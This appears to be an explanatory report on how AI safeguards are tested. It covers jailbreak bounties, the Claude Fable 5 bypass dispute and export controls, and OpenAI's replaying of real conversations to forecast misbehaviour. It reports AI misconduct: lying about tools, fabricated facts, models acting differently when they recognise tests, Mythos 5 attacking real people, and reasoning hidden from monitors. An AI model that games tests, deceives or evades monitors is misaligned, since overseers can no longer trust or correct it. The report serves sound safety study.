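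The reductions in flagged queries and extra computation are much better established. In a month of real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the version from early 2025. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, down from 23.7%. These figures matter for safety because a company is more likely to leave a filter switched on if it uses little computation and rarely annoys customers. Only deployment can show how often a filter interrupts real customers.

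The third version in the table is a counterexample to the popular lesson from the demo. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. A smaller group of expert red teamers outside the programme then found some, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Are safeguards getting harder to break?

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the first system, and more than seven hours in the second. That is about 42 times as long, which the institute rounds to 40.

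A UK government announcement described this as an improvement "between model generations". That goes further than the evidence, because the institute doesn't name the systems or say that the same company made both. The comparison also rests on one attack per system. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second, which largely explains the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. This is still progress, because amateurs can also use publicly known weaknesses.

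These hours aren't comparable with the 3,700 from Anthropic's demo, which include the time of everyone who failed. A closer comparison is the time each of the four successful participants spent, which was at least 33 hours. But those participants had a different task, and the institute's staff do this work professionally.

Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. That thirtyfold gap is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance depends on how much work the company puts into the safeguards, and most of that work has gone into a few subjects. The institute has found universal jailbreaks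 in every system it has tested.

More recent results suggest that strong protection now covers cyberattacks too but has not become much stronger. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the security vendor Penligent, the institute found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, and OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks before release.

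Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, a developer's main advantage is how quickly and how well it repairs its safeguards, and the repairs need testing too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute reported finding a jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

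## Claude Fable 5: flaws reported after launch, withdrawal and return

The UK AI Security Institute was still attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls after hearing of a way around those safeguards, and Anthropic cut off access for all its customers. It restored access on 1 July with an extra filter. By then people were arguing more about whether the flaw mattered than about whether testers had missed it.

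### A limited release for defenders

Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to offer to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, would use the model to look for flaws in critical software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before attackers had comparable models.

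The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

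Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic plausibly explains that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some patch without announcing it. But its two-week average repair time is probably too optimistic if it counts only finished repairs, because it leaves out the slowest ones.

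The limited release showed that defenders needed time mainly to fix flaws, since finding them had become easier than fixing them. A general release without safeguards would have shown this too, but attackers would have had the model at the same time.

The limited release taught Anthropic much less about safeguards, because the partners had permission to do what safeguards would block. Anthropic planned to try its new filters on a less dangerous Opus model first, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came with filters against cyberattacks. But the Opus models released to the public were weaker than the model Project Glasswing gave to trusted users, so nobody had yet seen what the public would do with the strong model and its filters.

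In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations to the project and repeated that it had not yet developed those safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. Outsiders can't tell which result changed the company's assessment that week.

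### What testers did before launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's safeguard classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that this affects under 5% of sessions.

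Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests of the safeguards against cyberattacks:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, later some steps of longer attacks |
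| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One attack on the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

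Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked.

The launch post summarised the bug bounty as more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. But participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and the outside firms mostly tested that setup too. Only the 2,000 private submissions targeted Fable 5. At the public bounty's success rate of two per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average, so finding none is almost no evidence about Fable 5.

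A thousand hours also isn't very long. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would have a 76% chance of finding none, though the comparison is rough because the subjects and tasks differed. Bounty participants also couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back a step after a block, both of which real attackers might do.

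Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards and 5% against Fable 5. This is much better evidence of an improvement, because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same.

The institute's findings are the least reassuring. Within hours, it got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, though it couldn't reliably get it to carry out a complete attack in the time available. It described these results as interim, from "a compressed testing window", and warned against using the number of hours to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic launched the model while the institute was still working on a stronger attack.

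This is the conflict that critics of iterative deployment describe, in which a company releases a product before its red team has finished. In its defence, Anthropic says it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable, and planned to detect successful attacks and fix the flaws they exposed. To do this, it began keeping all traffic with its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

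### Complaints and two bypass claims

The first fault that Anthropic corrected after launch was a set of deliberate limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities in work on frontier AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the limits with a safeguard that, like the model's other safeguards, passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic had described the original limits in the system card, so critics did not have to discover them by experiment, and a few outside readers could have raised the same complaint a week earlier.

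Security professionals found that Fable 5 refused even basic defensive work, which became a joke among them on launch day. Anthropic had expected this complaint. It had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filters should reach only material inside that margin, which the company didn't consider dangerous.

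Shortly after launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and that a review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous content past them.

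In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) nevertheless treats the restriction on cyberattacks as broken. This disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic counts something as a jailbreak of its safety systems only if it provides meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, while many others count any forbidden answer. Pliny probably succeeded by the looser definition, at least with the answers that did come from Fable 5.

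The second claim came from researchers at Amazon and had far greater consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got around the safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic links the export controls to this report alone, whereas CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes officials reacting to reports from both Amazon and another researcher.

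### The export controls

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass. It argued that new releases of leading models would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to everyone.

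The two sides describe the preceding hours differently. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

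A person close to the company also told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Officials could reasonably have approved the model on the evidence they had, then changed their minds when Amazon supplied more. But government testing before release gave Anthropic little protection from a government recall three days later.

Freifeld saw a copy of the letter that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent to Anthropic. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models. According to Dawn, which carried a longer version of the Reuters story, Lutnick relied on powers under a 2018 export control law that the government had not used this way before.

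### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws Amazon reported, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. A flaw that even Haiku can exploit is too easy to show what Fable 5 could have done with a harder one. Testing that would require trying the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparisons it describes all use the flaws in the report.

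Katie Moussouris, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she explains that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. In her view, the model had given them ordinary defensive help, which Anthropic couldn't block without making the model worse for defenders. She also argues that the controls would hardly slow attackers, who could turn to other models, including foreign ones not subject to US law. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

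More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders lost than of how serious the flaw was. The signatories also pointed out that rival models had similar abilities and faced no restrictions. R Street, a think tank, made the same complaint about GPT-5.5, saying the technique also worked on that model.

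The government didn't publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would be far more serious than anything Anthropic or Moussouris describes, and it would justify urgent action, but nobody has published evidence for it.

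In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order because the law didn't require it. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The two positions are compatible only if the government thought the model was too dangerous for foreign users even with strong safeguards.

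On the published evidence, the flaw looks minor. The government's best argument is that officials who hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards on a powerful hacking model can't know within hours how far the bypass goes, and that a short pause would do less harm than a wave of attacks. The official who spoke to Axios also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take weeks. But uncertainty about one bypass justifies a few days of checking better than almost three weeks. It is also a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were already using without those safeguards.

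Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules and a transparent process. Anthropic likewise supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out how officials may use it.

### The return, and who paid for it

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. No official statement or major report from that summer describes a second withdrawal. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, relays Anthropic's announcement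 that it would include the model in some subscriptions from 20 July.

Anthropic had trained another classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Like the results of its earlier trial of rapid repairs, this figure applies only to a known attack. Poireault (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also made Fable 5 more likely to refuse harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how much more likely. Moussouris had predicted this side effect, which ordinary programmers now faced because of a fix for a gap that Anthropic itself considered harmless.

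The suspension also hurt customers, who lost a tool they had begun to rely on, and the defenders in Project Glasswing, who lost Mythos 5 while they still had thousands of flaws to fix. By contrast, Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a bypass of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

Amazon could probably have found its bypass without a general release. Its cloud business was already a Glasswing partner and could have attacked Fable 5 before launch if Anthropic had asked. ALICE had reported inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, the category in which Anthropic places Amazon's finding. But the testers were trying to complete clearly offensive tasks, so a borderline success might not have counted for much. The launch showed that a government can see a flaw as an emergency even when the developer considers it trivial.

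Anthropic responded by drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The June proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. It doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, and that choice could decide a case like this one. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and an easy but useless bypass gets 0, 1, 3 and 3. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds fairly serious, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying seems more accurate, since an attacker gains nothing from useless help, however easy it is to get.

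Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks and promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards. In its system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

### Should developers delay public release?

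When Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, Willison called giving trusted teams extra time a reasonable trade-off because the security risks were credible. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published on the AI Futures Project's notes blog around the end of June, challenges that view. It recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

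The essay is mainly about two dangers: AI systems that take control to pursue their own goals, and a small group of people who use AI to seize power. It argues that a safety check just before public release would come too late. A company first uses a new model internally, where the model helps build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, the successor may inherit the problem. By the time the company considers releasing a system powerful enough to take over, that system may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape.

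According to the essay, delaying a release also does harm. While the public uses older models, the company's staff work with much better ones, so voters, officials and outside researchers don't know what AI can do. They also can't use the best models to study safety or to defend themselves. A limited release such as Project Glasswing provides some of the benefits of a public release, but the essay argues that it misses most of them.

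Misuse is the most obvious objection. According to the essay, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and in the long run it is likely, though not certain, to make things worse. One reason is that society prepares better for a series of small improvements than for a sudden large one.

That reason counts against skipping releases, because skipping makes each jump larger. It doesn't count against releasing every model three months late, since the steps stay the same size. But if progress speeds up, a steady delay can still leave the public further behind, because models improve more in three months.

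The essay also discusses the objection that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Filters like the ones Anthropic built into Fable 5 might reduce the problem. The author also allows that delaying public releases could be a first step towards delaying development itself, which might make the delay worthwhile despite its direct effects.

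Project Glasswing partly supports the case for delay, because defenders found thousands of serious flaws before the public had a comparable model. But attackers can exploit a flaw until maintainers fix it and users install the fix, so the value of each extra month depends on how fast maintainers work. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, which limits how much time one company can gain by holding its model back.

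Fable 5 was a compromise between release and delay. The public got the new model for most purposes and Opus 4.8 for hacking and most of biology. People could therefore see how much AI had improved at ordinary work, but they learned little first-hand about the abilities that worried Anthropic most. The export controls were closer to a pure delay, but they may have slowed internal use as well as public access, because they also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

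## Replaying real conversations to test a model before release

A developer can't watch the public use an unreleased model, but it has the conversations people had with earlier models. OpenAI replays these conversations with its unreleased models, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It announced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), along with forecasts it had checked against the models' behavior after release.

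### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message. It uses only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and software first removes account identifiers and other identifying details.
2. OpenAI discards the old model's reply and everything after it, and has the unreleased model reply instead.
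3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of fault on the list, OpenAI fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels replies. The share of replies that the grader labels as faulty becomes the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

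Suppose the unreleased model answers 200,000 old messages and the grader labels 30 of the answers as harassment. The forecast is then 15 cases per 100,000 replies. If the rate in real use is 20 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.33.

Freezing the grader before release prevents the company from changing its definition of a fault once it knows the outcome. But if the grader can't detect some type of fault, that fault will be missing from the counts both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

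### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involved harmful or forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

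The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after people had started using GPT-5.4 but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for most decisions about a launch. The largest errors are more worrying. OpenAI's announcement calls them "roughly 10x larger", and in the paper the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

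| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecasts predicted that this fault would almost disappear and that fabricated facts would halve, but both became more common. The forecasts did correctly predict that lying about tools would triple.

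OpenAI usually gets such warnings from its Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where they gave no prediction because none of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts. Without those three cases, replayed conversations were right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7, which reduces the lead from five cases to two.

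The difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how often a fault will occur. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, so the team's formula estimated 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Replayed conversations gave an estimate of 12.0, and the true figure was 11.4. Overall, though, the statistical evidence that replaying predicts better than difficult prompts is not strong. For the forecasts made before the release, chance alone would have produced a lead at least as large about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, but the team then found an error that had made the difficult prompts' estimates worse. Correcting it raised the figure to 4.7%, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation.

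OpenAI found that its forecasts from replaying conversations were no more accurate on average than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would commit every fault exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. It emphasises that replaying gave the smaller error for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But the overall comparison is fairer, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on faults that changed a lot and well on the rest, and nobody knows before release which faults will change.

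Still, a developer who always forecasts no change can never predict that something is about to get worse, so replaying can be useful even if its average error is no smaller. It could also become more accurate. To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. It often didn't, so the simulation itself was causing errors, probably because OpenAI didn't generate the replies with the same software that runs ChatGPT. The company says it has since fixed this. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

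Rates also change while a model is in use, which limits how accurate any such forecast can be. For a typical fault, the team found that the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of the variation during use probably came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

### The one new fault

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The company says its automated audit would have caught it before release. This is a retrospective result about a single, unusually common fault, so it isn't much evidence that the audit would detect subtler ones.

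For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. The team assumed that the audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault in 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000, would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, new faults more common than that were probably absent. But the assumption is the least supported part of this estimate, because ten examples of subtle, plausible dishonesty could be easy to overlook among 700,000 conversations.

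This method should easily detect a fault as common as the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. OpenAI could have replayed a week of old conversations, with the new version writing the answers, and counted the flattering ones before release. It would still have needed a grader for flattery, or an audit that treated flattery as misbehaviour.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs commands and sends network requests. One task can involve hundreds of these actions, and each depends on the state of other systems at that moment. OpenAI can't easily recreate that state weeks later. It also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

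Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, the second model wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. To make its responses realistic, the team gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They replayed about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given GPT-5.4, using the then unreleased GPT-5.5 instead.

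A third model, the judge, then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra information and in 49.5% when the simulator had all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a large improvement, but the judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect differences that it missed.

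When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, misbehaviour rates were about the same as in real use. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The method has no pass mark, so OpenAI had to decide how much worse was acceptable.

### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, which can make tests misleading if the model behaves differently in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 0.1% when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured failure rate will be

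0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%.

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%,

almost nine times higher. More test prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

OpenAI used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. It showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and, separately, for any reasoning about how people might be overseeing or grading it.

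| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
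| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model easily recognised the conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The close match between 5.1% and 5.4% is encouraging, but OpenAI made this comparison by using GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. In a real pre-release test, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that their style differs from its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide some reassurance. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, references to being tested appeared in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

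Written reasoning can also fail to show that a model recognises a test. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test, with no trace of this in its reasoning.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. Models that often guessed the purpose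 wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

A small experiment on a newer model found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are compatible with OpenAI's because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

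Believing that a situation isn't real can also make a model more dangerous. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. In reconstructions of the test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

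Awareness of being tested has become common in the newest models. The December 2026 findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) include a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it's true. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary use, because a model that often wonders about this with real customers too may not behave very differently in a test.

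Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model. Investigators examined its internal workings during audits and counted only cases where treating the situation as a test influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

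Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that their awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to nearly the American level within a few months.

OpenAI's comparison of replayed and real conversations used GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Someone would need to repeat it on models like Mythos 5.2 before assuming that they also fail to recognize replayed conversations as tests.

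### Testing without the developer's data

The best conversations for this purpose belong to the companies whose models need testing. To see what outsiders could do without that data, OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models.

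Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would commit a given fault less often in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to spot large problems but shouldn't rely on it to rank two similar models. It may work less well for other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models.

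Auditors also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes some faults hard to identify. For example, OpenAI counts a false statement as a fabricated fact when the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false. On the faults related to misalignment, the average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

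Reading a model's reasoning may soon help developers less too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the institute's tests, for example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If a model can work out a deception without writing it down, a grader that depends on written reasoning will undercount deception both before and after release.

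Outside testers are looking for other ways to make their tests realistic. The UK AI Security Institute has built a tool that imitates real deployment settings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, partly to detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. A developer could also run an auditor's grader on its users' conversations and share only the resulting rates. That would protect users' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to choose the conversations fairly.

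### What replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

OpenAI could detect rarer faults by replaying more conversations. For a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-ten-million fault at least once, it would need about 30 million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could in future need fewer replays by sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the fault occurs only in conversations about biology, which make up 1% of the total. Its rate within that group is then one in 100,000, so a million replays of biology conversations would produce about ten cases. The developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for the whole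 product. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky, and red teamers are the obvious people to ask.

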